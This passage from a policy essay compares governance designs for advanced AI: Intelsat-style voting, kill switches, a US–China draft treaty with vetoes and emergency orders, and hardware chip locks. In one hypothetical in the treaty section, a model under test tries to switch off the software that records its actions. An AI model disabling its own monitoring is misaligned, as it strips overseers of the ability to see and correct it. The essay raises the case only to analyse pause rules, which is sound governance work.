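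The treaty set a deadline to break deadlocks on certain matters. If sixty days passed without a decision, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5. This lowered the total needed to 69.5, exactly what the US, Canada, Australia and Japan had together. The European countries could delay a decision for two months, but to block it for longer they needed the support of Canada, Australia or Japan. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

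The lower requirement covered only the choice of satellite system, budgets, contracts and launches, and only where these concerned the first satellites and basic global coverage. It did not apply to usage charges, amendments or the terms for new members.

The requirement also became harder to meet as Intelsat grew. New members could together hold up to 17%, and the original members' shares shrank proportionally. At that limit, the US would have had about 50.6 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan a combined 7.1 or so. The US would still have needed 8.5 votes beyond its own, so those three countries would not have been enough. It would have needed at least one more supporter, though this could have been a new member rather than a European one.

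Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, about two years later than the treaty's target. Forethought reports that its members made most decisions unanimously. The sixty-day rule may have contributed, since countries that know they can be outvoted in two months have a reason to settle now. But the members also had much the same goal, a cheap and reliable satellite system, and might have agreed without any deadline.

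The US seems to have been satisfied. Its October 1967 proposal, reprinted in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, called the organisation a success and suggested a permanent rule requiring two-thirds of the voting power for all substantive decisions. It also offered to limit any one member to 50% of the votes. At that limit, the US would have needed 16.7 percentage points from other members, more than the interim treaty ever required. The US probably would not have offered this if it had suffered badly from deadlock. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

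Forethought's AGI proposal has no equivalent of the sixty-day rule. One could add such a rule by reducing the number of founders required from six to five after sixty days. In the disputed deployment, the five supporters could meet the founder condition by waiting sixty days, without persuading Germany or anyone else.

This kind of deadline was fairly safe for satellites, because choosing the wrong design risked wasted money or poor telephone service. With a dangerous AI model, the failure to agree may be what keeps people safe, and a deadline would remove that protection on a fixed date. A deadline would be more useful for adding a safeguard to a model that is already running, because delay is dangerous in that case.

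Forethought expects AGI to have much greater commercial and military value than communications satellites, so states may be less willing to share it. The US also depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, particularly for the machines that make advanced chips. This strengthens the allies' bargaining position but could also slow negotiations.

Intelsat's members expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the allies could accept poor terms in 1964 and look forward to better ones. Forethought's draft treaty copies this two-stage arrangement and calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI might greatly increase the American lead, and then the US would have less reason to give up control at the second negotiation and the allies would have less to threaten it with.

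### Why the US would have most of the votes

Forethought's main reason for giving the US a majority is feasibility. The US leads in AI, and if it does not join an international project, it will probably dominate the technology through its companies or a national programme. A majority would make joining more attractive and let the project take routine decisions quickly. The project would also be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council than one run by the United Nations.

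Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also opposes giving every country one vote, because about 100 smaller countries would then each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US. If votes instead tracked population, advanced AI might let a country gain votes by increasing its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought therefore prefers fixed voting shares.

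The same note explains why a check on the US matters. If AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain enough of an advantage to become a world government in practice. With several governments in charge, the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. This is a good argument for giving the allies real power, but it is much less clear that eight countries with 15% of the equity would have it, especially under a treaty without the founder condition.

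Forethought suggests that the allies could push the US to accept the project by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment or to close their markets to American AI. It adds that these threats may not need to be very credible, since the US would still control most of what happens. But weak threats would be enough only if the US gave up little by accepting the safeguards. Kill switches that could stop an American takeover would require it to give up much more, so the allies would need more serious threats to get them.

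Forethought concedes that its proposed group of founding members is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It also worries that an international project would be slow and bureaucratic, and would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather keep AI development in companies. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI, each regulated by the country where it is based, and that people and governments around the world be free to buy shares in them. Foreign governments could influence a company as shareholders and regulate its products in their own markets. The host government would promise not to nationalise it.

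Bostrom's case against an "Intelsat for AGI" is largely practical. A treaty would take longer to negotiate than an investment, and many governments might struggle to pay their share of a project large enough to lead the field. Companies can raise money from private investors and rely on existing property law. Wealthy and politically influential shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure. He grants that other countries might see a partnership between governments as more legitimate, and might prefer not to pay American taxes on their profits.

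Forethought reasonably replies that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power on this scale. It also expects a government to step in if a private company gets close to AGI. This would produce a hastily assembled national project with no role for other countries.

Open global investment differs mainly in that states would not vote on whether to stop or proceed. Either the company or its host government could stop a model from being trained or deployed. Foreign governments that saw a danger would have much less power to do so. Bostrom acknowledges that if several companies were competing, one that stopped might lose its place to another that continued.

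Bostrom suggests a kill switch to discourage the US from seizing a company, but no single country could use it. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running as long as they received at least *N*. Stopping them would therefore take *M* − *N* + 1 countries. The strictest version sets *N* equal to *M*, as with AI chips that lock unless every approving state signs. In Bostrom's example, any two-thirds of the countries can halt the data centres until they are satisfied that the host is respecting their rights. With nine countries, six could stop the data centres, which would need four messages to run. If all nine had stopped sending messages, any four could restart the work by sending them again.

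This is a sensible design for preventing a takeover. If American officials seized the data centres, all nine governments would probably notice, so six of them could agree to act. One government with a grievance could not hold up the project alone.

A kill switch that needs six countries would be a poor way to catch a dangerous model. With the invented error rates from the earlier nine-state example, it would almost never stop a safe step, but it would let through about 27% of the dangerous ones, compared with 0.002% if any one country could stop the work. Two separate mechanisms would protect better against both dangers. Shutting down the data centres would require six countries, while any one country could order a short pause of a single training run.

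## A draft US–China treaty with two vetoes and a 30-day emergency order

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any medium-sized training run before it began, whichever member country it was in. Either country, but no other member, could therefore block such a run in advance. Stopping a run already under way would be harder, because either country could probably veto an order to pause it.

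The treaty would restrict AI without creating a joint project. Companies and governments would keep their own chips, but every member would promise not to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that building it soon would by default lead to human extinction, and that learning to build it safely might take decades.

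A Coalition Technical Body would run the treaty from day to day under the Executive Council of the US and China. The technical body would track chips, monitor training and set detailed rules, and the Council would appoint its Director-General. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would have no vote. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to any of this.

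### Approving a training run

The treaty sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. The upper limit is 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the treaty. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in realistic use, which gives the following training times.

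| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. A hobbyist below that threshold could therefore reach the lower limit in secret but would need about two years to reach the upper one. The upper limit is low by industry standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train its V3 model.

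Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to do a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the legal maximum, which would take about 29 days on 200 H100s. China must first report the run to the technical body, with all the training code and data, and the body can refuse permission if its staff don't get enough access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the data centre and check that the company uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes.

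The treaty does not limit the grounds for refusing. The same procedure applies in every member country, so a French university would need American and Chinese signatures, but not a French one, for a run of this size. The technical body could relax the procedure for medical AI, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe, unless the US or China vetoed the exemption.

With the error rates from the earlier nine-state example, two independent inspectors would wrongly stop about 10% of safe runs and let through 9% of dangerous ones. They would wrongly stop far fewer safe runs than nine states with a veto each, but would let through far more dangerous ones.

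The inspectors have to be there in person because nothing can yet replace them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the required standard, including cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained.

### Pausing a run that has started

On the tenth day of the Shanghai run, the technical body tests a saved copy of the model and finds it trying to switch off the software that records its actions. The treaty allows the body to order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and to keep the run paused until it considers the run safe. China wants the model and objects to the pause.

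On a plain reading, China can veto an order to pause. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exceptions, and an order to pause is a decision in any ordinary sense. The commentary supports this reading, since Scher and colleagues explain there that the body can act quickly but that its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes the veto just as broadly.

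The US could reasonably counter that Article IV leaves it to the technical body to decide when a paused run is safe. The article also mentions the veto in its rule on exemptions but not in its rule on pauses, which might mean that the veto does not apply to pauses. This reading is weaker, because the drafters could easily have written an exception into Article III and did not.

If China can veto the pause, the US can presumably veto a decision to end one. Either veto restores the situation that existed before the technical body acted. If the body pauses the training run and China vetoes the pause, training continues. If the pause stands and the US vetoes the body's later decision that the run is safe, training stays paused.

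One refusal is therefore enough to prevent a run, but stopping it midway requires the technical body to issue an order and neither country to veto it. This seems backwards, because Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so some of the best evidence of danger will appear after the inspectors have approved the run. The treaty gives inspectors no right to withdraw that approval. One added sentence could fix this by making every pause take effect immediately and last for a set period, regardless of Council members' views.

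An undisputed pause would still leave the company with a partly trained model that it could run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That judgement is now more than a year old. *The Closing Window* (2026), which bases its proposal on this treaty, warns that if catastrophically dangerous models already existed, governments would have to monitor how people used them, even on small clusters of chips.

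### The thirty-day emergency order

The Director-General's stronger option for stopping the Shanghai run is to change the law. If inaction would be a security risk, he or she can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Council's approval.

Suppose the tests suggest that a new training technique has made models of this size dangerous. On day ten, the Director-General lowers the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Shanghai company has already used about 1.7 × 10²³, so it must stop within two days. The US wants to make the lower limit permanent, but China refuses. On day forty, the old limit returns, and the company finishes training about 18 days later.

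The emergency order has delayed the model by four weeks. Both governments could study it during that time, and every other developer in the coalition would also have had to obey the lower limit. But the country that wants to proceed only has to wait for the order to expire. Intelsat's sixty-day rule also set a deadline for disagreement, but it made decisions easier to pass, whereas this deadline cancels a safety measure that one of the two governments still thinks necessary.

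The draft treaty leaves unclear whether China could veto the order within the thirty days, and a real treaty would have to settle this. Emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that they cannot be vetoed until then, but the general veto has no exception for them. A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team instead describes the changes as effective for thirty days "unless the Council objects". If an objection required both members, the US alone could protect the order for the thirty days, but if one member were enough, China might end it on the first day.

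The treaty would also have to specify whether the Director-General can issue the same order again on day forty-one. Successive orders could keep the lower limit in force indefinitely without the Council's approval. Recalling the Director-General presumably takes both members, so China could not do it alone, but it could refuse to agree on a successor when the four-year term ends. The draft names no deputy, so there might then be nobody to issue emergency orders.

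The limits may need to be tightened fairly often. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, the upper limit would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years just to keep the most capable legal models at the same level. The treaty bans most research that would cause such progress, but nobody expects the ban to work perfectly.

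Emergency limits could last until both countries agree to lift them, rather than expire after thirty days. Either country could then keep a dangerous technique illegal for as long as it wanted, but it could do the same to a harmless one that the Director-General had misjudged. A sensible compromise would let one Council member extend an order once, by perhaps ninety days. The draft also allows emergency changes in either direction, so a Director-General could raise a limit to let someone train a model for defence against an attack. Extending an order that raises a limit would need more than one country's support.

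### Blocking an inspection

Inspectors would be present continuously at declared facilities, but a country that wanted to cheat would train its model somewhere else. If American intelligence suspected a secret data centre in China, the US could request a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. Article X requires the Council's consensus for these inspections, so China could block the request. The US could likewise block an inspection of a site in Nevada, and either country could block one in a friendly country.

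If both agreed, the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The members of the team would need approval from both the host and the country that asked for the visit. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

Scher and colleagues based these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. An equivalent rule for a council of two would let an inspection proceed unless both members objected. That rule might open military sites to more inspection than either government could accept, but without it the inspections offer little protection against the two countries most able to cheat.

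The US would still have its satellites and spies, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. The treaty also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. But evidence from these sources would have little effect under the treaty, because the Council would have to find that China had broken the rules, and China could presumably block that finding.

After that, the US could act alone. Article XII allows any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence to sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured action. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, though the US could presumably block a finding against itself. The treaty gives every member a way to stop another's training run without anyone's consent, but using it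 is dangerous because if the US could not insist on inspecting a building, it might bomb it because of a mistaken report.

### Lifting the limits

The treaty has no end date, and both Council members must agree to amend it. If they disagree about whether AI has become safe enough, the restrictions continue, so each country has a reverse veto over the whole halt. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

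The treaty's articles do not specify when the halt should end. The accompanying paper suggests conditions, including a research field with a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. It also suggests strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. It does not specify how many years are enough or who would certify the consensus. The global project would need its own rule for stopping and proceeding, so this condition postpones the problem. Barnett and Scher fairly list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

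In July 2026, Finke compared several kinds of condition for relaxing a limit on training. A fixed date is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race. A period without serious accidents is also weak evidence of safety, because the models in use would be smaller than the ones the parties wanted to build. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

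Tests of the models themselves can mislead too. In one example Finke gives, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had agreed to relax a limit on the basis of the first result would have acted too early.

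Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would start at once and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI that escapes human control. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.

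The new organisation's conditions would need the parties' approval, because Finke worries that an organisation deciding alone might be too lax or too strict. But the limits lapse on the fifth anniversary unless the parties agree to extend them, so a country that wanted to restart large training runs could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to end.

The treaties in Finke's survey suggest that this is a real danger. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries agreed to extend it shortly before it would have expired, but Russia later suspended its participation and the treaty has now ended. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, any one country could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. A safer version of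 Finke's plan would continue the limits after five years unless a supermajority voted to end them.

### Leaving the treaty

A country that cannot get the limits lifted might try to leave. Both proposals have a withdrawal clause like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and Finke only four.

Finke includes a withdrawal clause in case a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members with a four-month notice period could leave in time to stay ahead. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had longer notice periods. He would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

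Scher and colleagues instead want a country that leaves to be unable to race. During the twelve months, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and even afterwards other members can attack any project to build superintelligence. These terms would deter a government that intended to obey them, but one that had already decided to race would probably keep its chips and dare the others to respond. The paper therefore mentions stronger options, such as kill switches in each other's data centres or chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them.

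### Why only two countries have a veto

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for starting with such a small Council. The US and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and together they have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country. A treaty is also easier to adapt if fewer countries must agree to each change, which is important when the technology moves quickly.

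If each veto holder independently had a 3% chance of refusing a necessary change, a council of two would fail to adopt it about 6% of the time. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the 32 members of NATO. If all 33 had to agree, they would fail 63% of the time at the same rate of refusal. He suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide instead if unanimity seemed too unlikely.

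However, a majority of two is two, so the Council's only alternatives to unanimity are to let one country act alone or to give someone else a deciding vote. It also has no third member to mediate. The Council could admit more countries, but each would bring another veto. Scher and colleagues expect that it may need to admit them anyway, since other powerful states will join the treaty only if it serves their interests.

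Fairness is a more basic objection. Most members would have no vote on the rules, yet they would have to give up frontier AI, open their data centres to foreign inspectors and accept the risk of attack. They could propose amendments, which the Council could ignore, and join its discussions if invited. In return they would keep access to AI chips and have some protection from superintelligence. A government might accept these terms if it thought superintelligence was likely to kill everyone, but one that doubted this would see the treaty as two rivals dividing control of an industry.

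The two vetoes would also give the US and China leverage over each other. Sales of chip-making equipment between members need the Council's consensus, so China could block a Dutch company's sale to a factory in Texas over a tariff dispute, using the risk of the US leaving the treaty as a pretext. The US could respond by blocking equipment for China or refusing to approve the technical body's budget. Fear of retaliation might deter both countries, but if it didn't, the technical body could run out of money while both still had their chips.

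## AI chips that lock unless every approving state signs

Under the draft treaty, the US and China would both still have working chips no matter how badly they fell out. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie proposed building the agreement into the chips. A small processor attached to each AI chip would enforce rules that several states had signed, and the chip would lock when the signatures expired. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the work.

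### How a chip would enforce a rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it can read everything that goes into or out of the chip. A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection system wipes the secret keys inside. It could also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

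A limit on training is hard to enforce because thousands of chips share one training run and no chip can measure the total by itself. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each chip keep a list of how many operations every contributing chip has performed, and send the list along with its results. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the results to another, which does 1,000 more and passes them back. The list shows 2,000 and 1,000, so the total is 3,000. A single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and give 5,000. Even for a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

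A developer might try to reset the compute count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as new data. To deter this, the processors could delay outside data for three months unless an auditor had vouched for it. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take more than two years.

New rules would arrive as updates to the guarantee processor's software. The manufacturer would store in the processor the public key of each approver, meaning a state or bloc whose cryptographic signature is needed to change the rules. The processor would check the signatures on an update against these keys, ignore duplicates, and install the update only if enough approvers had signed.

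The rules have to expire because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any message telling it to stop. A reliable off-switch therefore requires a chip that needs regular permission to keep running and stops when that permission runs out. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since someone could carry the new permission into the data centre on a disk.

### What would have to be built and trusted

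As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed flexHEG claims, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development. A flexHEG prototype can measure a chip's power use, but it is far from being a chip that several rival governments would trust.

The enclosure may be the hardest part. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release while keeping tools out. Petrie and Aarne thought states could probably break into even the best enclosures, and when they wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the American standard for cryptographic hardware. An enclosure could still limit cheating if breaking into each chip took weeks of laboratory work, because a state might then unlock a few hundred chips but not the many thousands it would need for a frontier training run.

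Rival states would also have to believe that nobody had hidden a back door in the design. Publishing the design and taking finished devices apart would help. Aarne and Petrie suggest inspecting a random one in every thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 100 altered devices, it would be about 10%. Governments that trusted each other even less could put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have it lock if they disagreed. The states would also need a register of older chips without the lock, since a state could otherwise train its models on those.

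Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that a $10 million to $100 million project could produce a working version, and that deployment might take two to four years if the parts could be added to existing chips. If manufacturers had to build the parts into new chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for those chips to displace the others in frontier development. A manufacturer that had started in April 2025 would reach that point between late 2028 and early 2033.

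The US Congress has been working on a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to reveal whether anyone has smuggled exported AI chips to China. A House committee passed a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but it requires neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections could satisfy it, and that the government would have a year to impose even those.

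The chip industry's trade association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to a congressman who supports the bill, Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Even if the bill passed, it would only let one government learn roughly where its exported chips were, whereas flexHEGs would give several governments joint control over what the chips could do.

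*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world without relying on a trusted processor. This could help reveal a broken promise, but it would not lock any chips.

### Two opposite effects

In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie describe, every approver must sign each new set of rules. The rules last for a period they specify, such as three months, and then the chips lock unless some fraction of the approvers extends the old rules.

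Suppose the approvers are the US, China and the European Union. The current rules took effect on 1 January, limit training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, and expire on 1 April. In February, researchers find that models near this limit are more dangerous than expected. China and the EU want to lower the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP, but the US is content with the current one.

If the US refuses to sign, the limit stays at 10²⁶. The most risk-tolerant approver therefore decides whether to tighten a limit, and adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will be very tolerant. Loosening a limit depends instead on the most cautious approver.

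On 1 April, the default changes from the old rules to no computing at all. If extending the rules takes all three signatures, China can threaten to let the chips lock unless the US accepts 10²⁵, and the US can do the same unless China agrees to keep 10²⁶. The side that can better endure a lock will probably win, whether or not it is right about the danger. Either could also demand something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, because a general lock would then disable only its rivals' chips.

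This is a slow way to stop chips in an emergency. A government that discovers a danger on 2 January cannot stop anyone's chips until April. The average wait would be about six weeks, long enough to finish many training runs. Shorter lifetimes would reduce the wait, and Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the earliest versions so that bugs can be fixed quickly. But each expiry gives every approver another chance to hold out. If each of the three approvers had an independent 5% chance of refusing each time, and all had to sign, the chance of the chips locking at least once in a year would be 46% with three-month lifetimes and 84% with one-month lifetimes.

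### Three ways to extend the old rules

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines who can lock the chips, and also who can cheat.

| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals needed to lock the chips | Approvers needed for a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If one signature is enough, the US can extend the 10²⁶ limit by itself for as long as it likes. Even together, China and the EU cannot threaten to lock the chips, so they have little to bargain with.

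They could not rely on an American concession either. Suppose the US gives in and all three sign the 10²⁵ limit in March. The US could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load it onto the chips in one data centre. Those chips could not detect that newer rules existed, so the US could use them to train a model with ten times the computation its rivals are allowed.

If the chips need signatures from two of the three approvers, the US needs a partner whether it wants to keep the old limit or cheat. But China and the EU can lock the chips by refusing together, so they can dictate terms to the US. Any other pair could do the same to the third approver.

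If all three approvers must sign, an extension can't be kept secret from any of them. Any one approver can lock every chip by refusing to sign, and restarting the chips requires all three signatures. This is the pure asymmetric rule, except that the stop takes effect only when the current rules expire.

More generally, if an extension takes *k* of *n* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals lock the chips and *k* approvers can cheat together. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so if the rule requires one more signature, it takes one more state to cheat and one fewer to hold the chips hostage. Adding approvers is the only way to make both harder. With nine approvers and five required signatures, either would take five states, but nine approvers would find it harder to agree on new rules.

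### Remedies and their weaknesses

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority, or at least a significant fraction, of the approvers should have to agree to an extension. This works best in a large group whose members do not always take the same side. In a group of three, two close allies could extend the rules or let them lapse without the third's agreement. A major state that expected to be the third would probably refuse to join.

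Remote checks could catch a secret extension. Each chip would send a signed statement of which rules it was running, and would be unable to return to old rules after loading new ones. If the US kept one data centre on the 10²⁶ limit, the statements from its chips would reveal this. But the US could claim that the chips had been lost in transit and move them somewhere secret. The approvers could respond by refusing permission to each missing chip, but they would have to prove that no approver had secretly granted it, and the absence of a signature would prove very little.

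To deal with this, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details to further research. The state that the device is meant to restrain would presumably hold it, so the enclosure would have to be very hard for that state to breach.

Another approach is to make a lock less damaging. When the rules expire, the chips could revert to a fallback that lets small clusters run anything and large ones run only models already approved as safe. A hospital could keep using an approved model, while a company training a new one on a large cluster would have to stop. Aarne and Petrie think such a fallback might make extensions unnecessary, because letting the rules expire would no longer be catastrophic.

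The fallback protects users only if the approvers cannot take it away, but this permanence is also its main weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation. If a model approved in 2028 turned out in 2030 to be useful for making biological weapons, the approval would still stand. The fallback would also be technically very difficult to include in early versions.

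The approvers could also limit future rules, for example by programming the chips to reject any update that discriminates against a particular state. This would make majority voting on new rules more acceptable to a state that feared being outvoted. But a chip cannot easily detect discrimination. It would classify a rule that slowed down one type of chip as neutral even if only Chinese companies used that type.

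A ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter, is easier to program. Designers could create one by leaving out forced updates, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from abusive new rules, but it would also prevent anyone from tightening the rules in response to new evidence of danger. In the three-approver example, the 10²⁶ limit could never be lowered.

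Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a world that had just suffered a serious AI incident. Governments could first ban nearly all large computations, then permit particular kinds as they proved safe. But the initial ban would weaken over time. The US–China draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after five years would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

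### The case for living with the veto

None of these remedies removes the veto over frontier research without creating another problem, and Aarne and Petrie consider whether keeping it might be better. They cite the principle that AI should advance only with every major party's consent, and they also make a strategic argument. A state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI may fear that a rival will soon be able to dominate it, and may be tempted to attack first. A veto would give this state lasting influence without a war, because it could insist that the leader slow down or share its technology. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly. They compare it to deterrence through threats to sabotage rivals' AI projects, but a veto would not require physical destruction.

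This is a decent argument for the weaker states, but Aarne and Petrie themselves expect that major states would not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even with a fallback that kept other uses running. A government might tolerate a three-month pause to investigate an accident, but it is much less likely to give a rival the power to end its AI programme.

A state with chip factories could also leave the agreement and start making chips without the lock, though the others would have some warning while it did so. No state can currently make the most advanced chips alone, so it would probably need partners. The veto would therefore constrain states with no chip industry the most. A time limit on each refusal would make the veto easier for the stronger states to accept, but it would have the same drawback as the thirty-day emergency order in the US–China draft.

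### Would states keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would cheat. There are two rival blocs, and each either obeys the agreement or secretly breaks it to get ahead. Once one is caught, the other stops obeying too, and they race. The model gives continued cooperation a value of 1 to each bloc, winning the race a value of *U*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. If *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first to cheat wins if it does not, a bloc has no reason to cheat as long as:

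*U*(1 − *p*)*w* < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. The agreement is then stable if the first cheater's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. They think chips that can report violations quickly would probably keep that chance below 74%.

The threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls to 56%. If it is worth three times as much, the threshold falls to 37%, so a bloc would cheat even if it expected to lose the race more often than not. Aarne and Petrie set *U* at 1.5 as a compromise between states that care mainly about keeping what they have, for which *U* would be close to 1, and states that want as much territory and wealth as possible, for which it could be from 2 to 10. They base the 10% partly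 on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%.

If the race is dangerous enough, cheating is not worthwhile even for a bloc that is certain to win. The stated threshold for this danger is 1/*U*, but the inequality implies 1 − 1/*U*. The two are equal only when *U* is 2. When *U* is 10, the risk of catastrophe must reach 90%, not 10%, to deter such a bloc from cheating.

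The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which makes racing look worse than it probably would to a real government. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%. Under the original assumptions, though, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning would do better to join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at above about 17%.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported what they were doing and did not lock. Each side could then respond to cheating at once by using its own chips freely. This is also dangerous, since both sides would own many unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race.

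A state that found a software flaw might unlock thousands of its own chips while its rival's were still subject to the lock. If this raised its chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be in its interest unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 26%. It could improve its chances further by refusing to sign the next extension, if that alone would lock its rival's chips.

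## The United Nations Security Council veto

Five rival governments have held vetoes in the United Nations Security Council since 1945, and none has left the organisation. The Council runs no technical project, but its record is useful evidence of what a veto does, because no other body has let great powers block one another for so long.

### What a permanent member can block

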